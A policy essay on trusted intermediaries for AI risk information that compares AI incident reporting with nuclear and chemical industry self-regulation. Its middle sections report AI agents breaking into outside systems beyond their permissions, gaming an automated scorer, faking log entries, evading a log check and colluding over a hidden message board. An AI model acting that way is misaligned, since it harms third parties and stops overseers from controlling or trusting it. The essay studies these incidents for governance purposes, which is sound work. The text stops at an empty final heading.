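# Trusted intermediaries and industry coalitions for AI risk information: precedents from other fields

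## What AI developers know about risk and why it stays inside the company

A trusted intermediary is a body that receives sensitive information from companies and decides, under agreed rules, who else learns what. Nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity and child protection all have such bodies. Some are industry coalitions, meaning nonprofits that the companies found, fund or govern. Governments run others, and a few are independent of both. In several of these fields, legislators have also passed laws that reward companies for disclosing what went wrong or require them to do so. Researchers, companies and governments now disagree about whether artificial intelligence needs similar bodies, who should receive the information, and on what legal terms.

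Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, know things about those models that outsiders cannot find out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers know what data they used for training, which safety problems came up during development and how the models did on internal evaluations, but they leave much of this undisclosed. Policymakers therefore make decisions without evidence that already exists. Even the victim of an incident may not know whose AI system was responsible. In July 2026, the model-hosting platform Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by an autonomous AI agent, and the public learned whose agent it was five days later, when OpenAI said the agent was its own (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

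### Four kinds of risk information

Risk information is what a developer knows about dangerous capabilities, failures, weaknesses and attacks concerning its models.

Developers mostly discover dangerous capabilities by testing whether a model could help someone cause large-scale harm. In 2024, for example, OpenAI rated its model o1 a "medium" risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, 2025). Such a rating is easy to publish, but the prompts and answers behind it would be more useful to another developer and more dangerous to make public.

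A weakness in safeguards is often a jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model answers it even though its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on a rival's.

Attacks on the developer include ordinary hacking and data poisoning, in which an outsider adds doctored examples to a model's training data to make the model misbehave. *AI Integrity* (2026), a policy paper on hidden backdoors in models, treats data poisoning as a threat that the older cybersecurity exchanges do not focus on.

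AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks through software) also do things no one told them to do. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them.

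In October 2026, US agencies named events of this kind "super intelligence control incidents", using the administration's current term for AI in general. A control incident is significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises its operator's limits or oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident. If an agent sends money to the wrong account on its own initiative, that is a control incident. But if it sends the money because an attacker hid an order in a web page it read, the agencies count the action as instructed and the attacker as the cause.

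The visa applications hurt nobody, which makes it harder to bring them under incident laws. Near misses, events that caused no harm but easily could have, matter a great deal in many safety systems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the definitions of an AI incident now in use and finds that they disagree on whether to include near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes them. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that causes actual harm, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 also mostly requires actual harm, but it makes an exception for a model that deceives its own developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. On the published facts, the visa applications probably fall outside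 both laws, though they fit the federal definition of a control incident rather well.

Developers do not know everything either. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Signs of trouble are also spread across cloud providers, partner companies and the firms that build products on a model. An intermediary could therefore learn something that no single contributor knew, which is a separate reason to have one.

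### Sharing, reporting and response

Information sharing, incident reporting and incident response work differently, but much of the debate treats them as one activity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry coalition of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, runs a voluntary sharing scheme among its members. Its issue brief of 12 May 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguishes the three as follows.

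| | Timing | Direction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Continuing, with no particular event to set it off | Several ways, among companies, researchers and governments | Collective learning and prevention |
| Incident reporting | After an event that meets set criteria, within a fixed period | One way, usually from company to authority | Awareness and oversight |
| Incident response | In real time, once someone has identified the incident | Depends on the case | Containment and repair |

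Suppose an agent under test finds a stored password and uses it to enter another firm's server. The developer's engineers respond by stopping the agent, cancelling the password and saving the logs. If the event meets the legal criteria, the company reports it to the designated body. Under SB 53, this is California's Office of Emergency Services, and the deadline is normally 15 days. Sharing means telling rival developers which gap in the test set-up let the agent out, so that they can look for the same gap in theirs. It is usually voluntary and works best before the rivals have had an incident of their own.

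Response is the least settled of the three. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, plans to revise its core guidance on incident response. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants in the agency's workshop warned that failures of AI agents may unfold faster than people can react.

The Forum concludes from this distinction that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing forum can trigger a duty to report. It also warns that overly broad definitions make serious reports hard to find among trivial ones, and that deadlines produce unreliable reports when they assume a finished root-cause analysis. It adds that a duty to report doesn't by itself create the capacity to respond. These points are plausible, but the Forum represents the companies that would have to report, and they benefit from narrow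 duties. The Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary channels, but one can accept its definitions without accepting that limit. Hoefer notes that researchers at GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommend widening reporting regimes to include near misses.

### Reasons for silence

Lawsuits are an obvious worry, because a plaintiff can use a candid report's account of what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. The federal guidance of October 2026 calls for detailed records and after-action reports but, as the National Law Review points out, does not address legal privilege.

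Companies also worry about penalties, because regulators and prosecutors can read the same documents. In December 2026 the US Justice Department announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programmes of companies that build or use AI, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026).

Disclosure also hurts a company's reputation, because it draws criticism that rivals avoid by staying silent. When Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false tip, the police complained that detecting and reporting it had taken about two months.

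Sharing test results and training data can expose trade secrets because they can reveal how a company builds its models. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) warns that companies may withhold information from government AI safety institutes that pass it on too freely. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the Biological Weapons Convention, where fear of exposing intellectual property led to under-reporting.

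Competition law limits what rivals may tell one another. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that uncertainty about those limits can deter developers even from cooperation that a court would probably uphold.

In the United States, once a report reaches a government agency, anyone may request it under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but the agency, and ultimately a court, decides what the exemption covers.

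Information hazards are harms that could come from true information reaching people who misuse it. For example, attackers can use a published jailbreak until someone fixes it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 mentions safety resources too sensitive for public release.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Information hazards endanger the public, but they are a much weaker reason to withhold information from a body that can keep it secret than to avoid publishing it, though each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Fear of lawsuits is harder to judge, because a person harmed by a system has a fair claim to the record that the company wants to withhold. Companies' fear of competition law seems stronger than the law justifies. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former US antitrust officials said in September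 2026 that existing law already leaves room for genuine safety cooperation. However, agency statements do not stop private plaintiffs from suing, and talks between rivals about release dates or the pace of development come much closer to what the law forbids than exchanging jailbreaks does. The agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

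It is very hard to tell how much each of these reasons discourages reporting, because there is no record of the reports that companies never file. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) raised liability as a basic obstacle and thought that companies without protection may have strong reasons to suppress what they know. This is a reasonable judgement about incentives, but nobody there had counted suppressed reports. In at least one case, a company did report on its own initiative. Anthropic told the government about the visa applications before federal officials had set up a process for receiving such reports.

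### Five questions to ask of any intermediary

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), Wei and Heim study nine incident-reporting systems in safety-critical industries. They describe such systems along seven dimensions: the policy goal, who submits and receives reports, the type of incident, how far the risk has materialised, whether anyone enforces reporting, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what follows a report. Five simpler questions cover most of these dimensions and also apply to bodies that do more than collect incident reports.

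1. Who must report, and who may? The law can put a duty on the developer and leave employees, users and outside researchers free to report if they wish. It can also make harm reportable and near misses optional.

2. Who holds the report? It may be a regulator, a public body with no power to punish, an industry coalition or an independent institute. A company will probably write more guardedly to an office that can fine it, whatever that office promises.

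3. Who sees it? Access can come in tiers. The participants in the risk-modelling workshop favoured sharing general insights widely and keeping detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. De-identification, the removal of details that would show who filed a report or whom it concerns, lets more people read it but costs some of the detail. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests dropping free narrative in favour of categories broad enough for each to hold a fair number of reports.

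4. What protection does the reporter get? A safe harbour spares a company some legal consequence if it meets stated conditions, such as prompt disclosure. A reporting privilege keeps the report itself out of court proceedings or public-records requests. A company can have either without the other, and a privilege for the report need not cover the underlying facts, which a plaintiff may still prove by other means.

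5. What happens next? The holder may warn other companies, publish statistics, send inspectors, impose a fine or do nothing at all. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, recommends that sharing bodies put speed and usefulness ahead of completeness.

There are seven main proposals for getting this information out of companies. The first is for an industry body to inspect its own members, with a regulator able to act if the body fails to discipline them. The second is for rivals to form coalitions and pool sensitive data about threats and weaknesses. People who see fear of punishment as the main obstacle tend to prefer the third, a public body that collects reports and cannot punish. The fourth is for an independent institute to examine confidential evidence and publish a verdict on it. The fifth is compulsory reporting, whose advocates doubt that companies will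 volunteer the worst news under any arrangement. The sixth is to offer companies legal protection in exchange for disclosure, so that they lose less by disclosing than by keeping quiet. The seventh is to rely on public disclosure and liability instead of confidential channels.

These views are often combined in practice. EU Regulation 376/2014, on the reporting of aviation occurrences, pairs compulsory and voluntary reporting with non-punitive treatment of the reporter and mandatory de-identification. *Beyond Predictable Paths* proposes a similar mixture for the reporting duties in the EU's AI Act.

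## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 came to light

Several of these proposals assume that a developer knows about its incidents and then decides whether to tell anyone. In 2026 developers could mostly make that decision themselves because, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no escape by an AI agent has clearly met the threshold of a US state reporting law. But in two of the three cases with full dates, the developer took about two months to discover the incident.

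The table gives three intervals for each of six cases. "Detection" means detection by the developer, and a dash marks a missing date.

| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to notice of victim or government | Detection to publication | Who found it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in (OpenAI) | 8 days (11 to 19 July) | 1 day (20 July) | 2 days (21 July) | Hugging Face |
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | Up to 54 days (19 June to 12 August) | At least 29 days (10 September) | At least 43 days (24 September) | OpenAI, searching old runs |
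| Entry into three companies (Google) | – | – | Nearly two months | – |
| Four cybersecurity-test incidents (Anthropic) | – | – | – | Anthropic, searching old runs, for at least three |
| 20 visa applications (Anthropic) | – | – | – | Anthropic, it seems |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 72 days (18 July to 28 September) | 9 days (7 October) | 11 days (9 October) | Anthropic |

### Hugging Face

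Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off, and were not supposed to have internet access. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then it had reported the attack to the police but did not know whose model was responsible.

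OpenAI's first public statement credited its own security team with discovering the activity, but the timeline it published on 26 August is less flattering. On 17 July the company contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later an alert went off about agents inside OpenAI's network, and nobody connected the two events. On 20 July OpenAI's engineers found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server. The two companies identified the source of the break-in by combining their evidence, and OpenAI told the public the next day.

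OpenAI disclosed quickly once it understood what had happened, but it had missed several earlier chances to understand. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal software server. They took the server offline and told its vendor about the flaw, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The people in charge of incident detection did not realize at the time that agents were passing messages to one another. The agents could also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials from its security-monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI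 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The alarms of 27 June and 5 July were near misses, but nobody at OpenAI had classed them that way, so a duty to report known incidents would probably not have applied to them.

### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI had asked an internal model to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When the model could not get the figures, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by the agency Services Australia, and read non-public files. The site holds aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

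The breach took place early on 19 June, Australian time, according to government documents summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI also dates it to June. Some news reports, such as KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), give 18 July, probably a mistake for 18 June, which was the date in the United States when the breach happened.

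Neither OpenAI nor any Australian agency noticed the Medicare breach when it happened. After the Hugging Face case, OpenAI began searching its earlier training and test runs. On 28 July, midway through that search, OpenAI (2026) said publicly that it had so far found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face case. Its security team had logged the Medicare breach by 12 August.

OpenAI then took four more weeks to write to Services Australia. It sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it in a routine sweep the following afternoon. The Australian government was responsible for some of the later delay, as the prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, after speaking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He called the way OpenAI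 had notified the government unacceptable and said an inquiry would examine possible criminal charges and the Australian security agencies' failure to spot the intrusion.

OpenAI apologised on 29 September, saying that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. It also said its agents had used the websites of three other bodies, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, the Victorian health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, in ways OpenAI had not intended. The incidents differed in seriousness. At the institute, for instance, the agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public. OpenAI promised technical help and an Australian task force with independent experts to work on coordination between developers and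 governments (News, *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites*, 2026).

Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Waiting did not make the company's report more accurate, although that is the usual defence of waiting and the idea behind the Frontier Model Forum's warning about rushed deadlines. OpenAI wrote in its September email that it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials. In its apology 19 days later, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

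### Google's and Anthropic's incidents

Google's case looks most like a company keeping quiet about something it knew. Its Gemini model hacked three companies during a test that an outside lab ran. According to Fischer and Presta, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. This timeline doesn't establish when the three companies found out.

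Anthropic's first disclosure came on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's, and the timing suggests that the Hugging Face case prompted it. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, spread over six runs by TechSpot's count, in which Claude had broken into three organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration in a contractor's test environment had connected them. By September the company's account covered four incidents, but not a fifth that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had found in its own tests of a Claude model and reported on 4 August.

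The visa applications and the Philadelphia tip became public on 9 October. Anthropic had set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model filled in a form on one of these pages, a police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a killing. The Los Angeles Times reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) that the tip went to spam, so no investigator saw it, and that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them.

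The delay that the police complained about was mostly a delay in detection, which Hoefer also distinguishes from reporting. According to the dates in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the notice. A rule requiring notice within a day of discovery would have shortened that delay by eight days, and the 83-day delay in the Medicare case by about 28. Such a rule would help, but most of the delay in both cases occurred because nobody was looking for the problem.

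The first visa applications dated from May, more than four months before the public heard of them. Anthropic did not identify the government sites involved in its October disclosures because the affected bodies had asked it not to, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Victims can have their own reasons for keeping an incident quiet, and an intermediary would have to deal with those as well as the developer's.

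### METR's investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI allowed outsiders to examine the Hugging Face case. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, joined them. They spent six days in OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no fee but used free computing credits that it values at about $400,000. It published its findings on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

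The investigators read more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to their message board, and about 1,300 logs that included the models' unedited reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had made inaccessible, and they could request data from OpenAI's systems but not retrieve it themselves. OpenAI chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions to investigate. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, except the general terms of the engagement. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report says so.

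METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of them had tasks that were impossible as set, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI had said in July that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help other agents. They also put great effort into evading a check on their logs that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built.

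How much the investigators learned depended heavily on how long they stayed. OpenAI first offered two days and about 285 logs, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, the team finally received nearly 1,200 logs, covering most of the agents that had used the board. Ajeya Cotra of METR said the team's view "changed in big ways" over the six days, in a New York Times article that The Indian Express carried as *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. A report written after the first visit would have been considerably worse in ways readers could not have detected.

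METR's terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response, how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July fell outside the dates they covered, although Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks it probably matters more than the Hugging Face attack for judging how severe the incident was. OpenAI's own report covers that period, but METR did not see it before publication or check it.

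There was also far more evidence inside the scope than three people could read, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR did not catch them lying, but it is not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

METR depends on good relations with developers, and it writes that the fear of discouraging future invitations affected some of its decisions about editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. This is a weakness of letting the company under investigation decide whether to admit the investigator. Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR on better terms. It concerns Anthropic's own incidents, runs for eight weeks, covers logs from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential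 information.

### The incidents nobody has found

These six cases became known because a victim noticed, a newspaper asked questions or a developer searched its old logs, so they are not a representative sample of incidents. Outsiders have found others by chance. For example, according to The Insider, the research lab Transluce spotted a failed attack on the US Education Department's website by agents that probably belonged to OpenAI.

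METR documented 44 incidents of agents knowingly acting against their users' intentions in a May 2026 report, before any of the six became public. The report was based partly on confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The 44 incidents included escapes from test environments and faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Most drew far less attention than the Hugging Face incident.

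Of these searches, only Anthropic's first review yields a rough incident rate, of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That rate counts only break-ins that the reviewers recognised in cybersecurity tests at one company, so it is weak evidence about agents working for customers or about companies that have not searched. A developer with no known incidents may have well-behaved agents, or it may not have looked. Even a careful search relies on logs, and METR found that agents had faked entries in about 7% of the logs it examined. The fakes it caught were small and obvious tests, and it could not rule out subtler ones.

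## The case for an industry body that inspects its own members

METR's investigators entered OpenAI's offices by invitation, and OpenAI chose the dates they could study. A company that joins an industry body with a strong inspection programme gives up that control, because membership requires it to accept inspection. Supporters add that such a body can pay for better experts than a government can and push its members beyond the legal minimum. Their main example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which has inspected American nuclear power plants since the early 1980s.

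### How INPO inspects nuclear plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission on the accident called for strict government standards, but it also wanted the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. According to the US *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, they committed to it because they recognised that each utility's actions affect all the others. Joseph Rees named his 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, after this predicament. In Rees's account, the utilities had operated independently before the accident, and fear of the unsafe companies among them brought them together.

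*Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter in the report of the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, cites Rees and describes INPO's method as a possible model for offshore drilling. In 2010 INPO covered 66 sites with 104 reactors, run by 26 utilities, and inspected each site every two years. Each team has about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. They spend two weeks studying the site's data, two weeks at the plant, and one or two weeks writing up their findings and reviewing them with INPO's president. They watch operators handle simulated emergencies and look at maintenance, training and how staff correct mistakes. INPO avoids checklists so that plants don't aim at ticking boxes. It posts lessons that would help other plants on a private website,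 without naming the plant inspected.

All this takes money and skilled people. INPO had about 400 employees and a 2010 budget of $99 million, or roughly $950,000 per reactor. It matches industry salaries, which a public agency usually can't.

Each site receives a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathers the chief executives of all the utilities in a private room and tells them every site's grade. Attendance is compulsory, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). About 40% of sites get a 1, another 40 to 50% get a 2, and most of the rest get a 3 or a 4. A chief executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it on the spot. At the conference dinner, in front of all the attendees, INPO congratulates only the plants that got a 1. Michael Morris, who then chaired the utility American Electric Power, told Claims Journal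 that he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units and knew less about its coal plants.

The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that insures the plants against damage and lost power, looks at the grades in INPO's office and charges the best sites less. It expects its policyholders to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, and by 2010 no utility had tried the second option. According to the oil spill commission, the insurer's board would quickly discuss withdrawing cover from a utility that left INPO. Leaving would therefore be very expensive, even though membership is legally voluntary. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

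INPO operates alongside a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses plants, inspects them and fines their owners. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that INPO has no legal authority and describes how the two bodies shared information. Under rules from August 1990, the NRC's inspector at each plant had to read INPO's report and check that the utility had told the NRC about any serious safety problem in it. The inspector could not take a copy away or use the report as grounds for action. This let utilities be fairly candid with INPO, and the NRC could still act on what its own inspectors found.

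A regulator may be tempted to leave its own work to the private body. In 1982 the NRC cut its special inspections of plant management from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. But the NRC still carried out about 6,000 other inspections a year, and in 1991 GAO found no evidence that it was substituting INPO's evaluations for its own.

It is hard to say how much safer INPO has made the plants. The oil spill commission credits the industry with far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and with cutting collective radiation accident rates to a sixth of their level in the 1980s. But every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that INPO inspected some plants with too little rigour and has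 asked whether a body can be impartial when the industry pays for it. That question is fair, but joint funding gives INPO a protection that an ordinary auditor lacks, because a utility with a bad grade cannot hire a different inspector.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's hardest early case was Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history of the dispute in a long letter, which Philadelphia Electric sent to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

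In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline at the plant and told the chief executive. A year later they gave it a 5. The *Peach Bottom chronology*, by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, reports 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in how staff did their jobs. Pate wrote to the chief executive, met him privately and sent a team back to check on progress, but found the managers defensive. In October 1986 the plant's rating improved slightly, to a 4.

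On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The company then investigated and heard allegations that nearly every control-room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some point in the months before.

At the company's request, INPO formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. The company sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. In August INPO told a committee of the company's board that the plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that any improvements were unlikely to last because head office had not changed. The plant received another 5 at the next inspection. In December the company refused to let INPO see its files on the sleeping operators, and relented only after Pate insisted. The files included a report of a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

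Several top executives eventually lost their jobs, and the oil spill commission treats the case as the moment when INPO proved its power. The commission also says that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to close the plant, but Pate, in a letter written within a year of the shutdown, attributed the order to the reports of sleeping operators. His letter is better evidence because he wrote it so soon afterward and had good reason to claim credit for INPO.

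INPO correctly identified bad management 27 months before the shutdown, but the plant kept running, even after INPO rated it a 5. By 2010, according to the commission, a 5 would trigger a shutdown. INPO also had to argue for access to evidence that a regulator could have demanded. Its criticism probably contributed a lot to the change of management, but it had much more influence once the NRC had closed the plant and the company needed permission to reopen it.

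### Can the public see the reports?

INPO officials told GAO that publishing INPO's evaluations would make utilities less candid and more defensive. They thought a utility facing public criticism would aim only to meet the legal requirements rather than exceed them. This is plausible, although utilities also benefit from the secrecy.

In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, a campaign group sued after the NRC refused its Freedom of Information Act request for INPO's reports on significant events at plants. INPO had given the agency these reports voluntarily, and the NRC withheld them under the Act's exemption for confidential commercial information. Under a 1974 test, information was confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would cause substantial competitive harm to its supplier.

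A district court sided with the NRC in 1990. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that result, with then-Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissenting. The court created a new test that lets the government withhold information a company provides voluntarily if the company would not customarily release it to the public. The older, stricter test still applied to information that companies had to hand over, so a company had better protection if it volunteered a report than if it waited for an order.

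Later law has removed most of that advantage. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the requirement to show substantial competitive harm. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It left open whether the promise is necessary. Compulsory reports can now qualify as confidential on much the same terms as voluntary ones. But a 2016 amendment to the Act allows an agency to withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure.

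An AI developer that volunteers a report to a federal agency could therefore have fairly strong protection against public-records requests if the contents count as commercial information. The exemption doesn't protect the report from a subpoena.

Even when secrecy works as intended, it can leave the public less informed. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In February 1990, for example, NRC staff were drafting a notice about badly set relief valves at three plants, but dropped it when INPO issued its own warning. The utilities had the information, but the public did not learn that the NRC thought the problem might affect other plants. These cases were few compared with the roughly 90 notices the NRC published each year, and much of the underlying information was public anyway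 in the utilities' event reports. GAO still recommended that the NRC publish its notices whatever INPO had done.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried to regulate itself with much weaker oversight. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Canadian chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and communication with the public. In the programme's early years, they largely assessed their own compliance.

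The oil spill commission noted that the association could expel members, but it attributed the programme's success mainly to executives of leading firms putting pressure on laggards at industry meetings.

In a 2000 paper, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They took the emissions that about 3,600 American plants had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996 and weighted them by toxicity. They then compared members with non-members, judging each plant against others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and the evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can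 benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a harsher conclusion about pollution. They examined data on more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But their companion study found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by roughly two-thirds.

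The accident result makes it harder to dismiss Responsible Care as public relations. One explanation is that an accident can damage the company's own plant and kill its workers, whereas routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, a voluntary programme may work reasonably well where it helps companies avoid their own losses. Both studies rely on statistical corrections for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, so their estimates are less certain than their precision implies.

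In the mid-2000s, the American association began requiring its members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. The data in all three studies end before then, so they can't show whether certification solved the problem.

### Why INPO was stronger

Companies in both industries felt strongly that an accident at one could hurt them all. Bhopal damaged the reputation of chemical companies in general, much as Three Mile Island damaged that of nuclear utilities. The feeling was probably stronger among the utilities, which were few, ran similar reactors and depended on one regulator for permission to operate. But that feeling alone cannot explain why INPO had so much more control over its members.

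Inspection is a clearer difference between the nuclear and chemical industries. Executives can put pressure on a laggard only if they know which company it is, and INPO's inspectors told them. The sanctions also differed. A badly run nuclear plant paid more for insurance, while a chemical company risked at most expulsion from a trade association.

The Environmental Protection Agency regulated the chemical industry, but it enforced pollution law, not the industry's codes, and much of the pollution in these studies was legal. In the nuclear industry, by contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could close a plant whose management the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had criticised.

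The oil spill commission gives two examples of self-policing where the government stepped back. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities persuaded the government to leave toxic coal ash to a voluntary plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it. The oil spill commission picked these cases to make a cautionary point, but they fit the pattern at Peach Bottom.

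There are too few programmes to show how much each feature contributed. Inspection, penalties and a regulator probably reinforce one another, because members fear a poor grade more when an insurer and a licensing agency may react to the problems behind it.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

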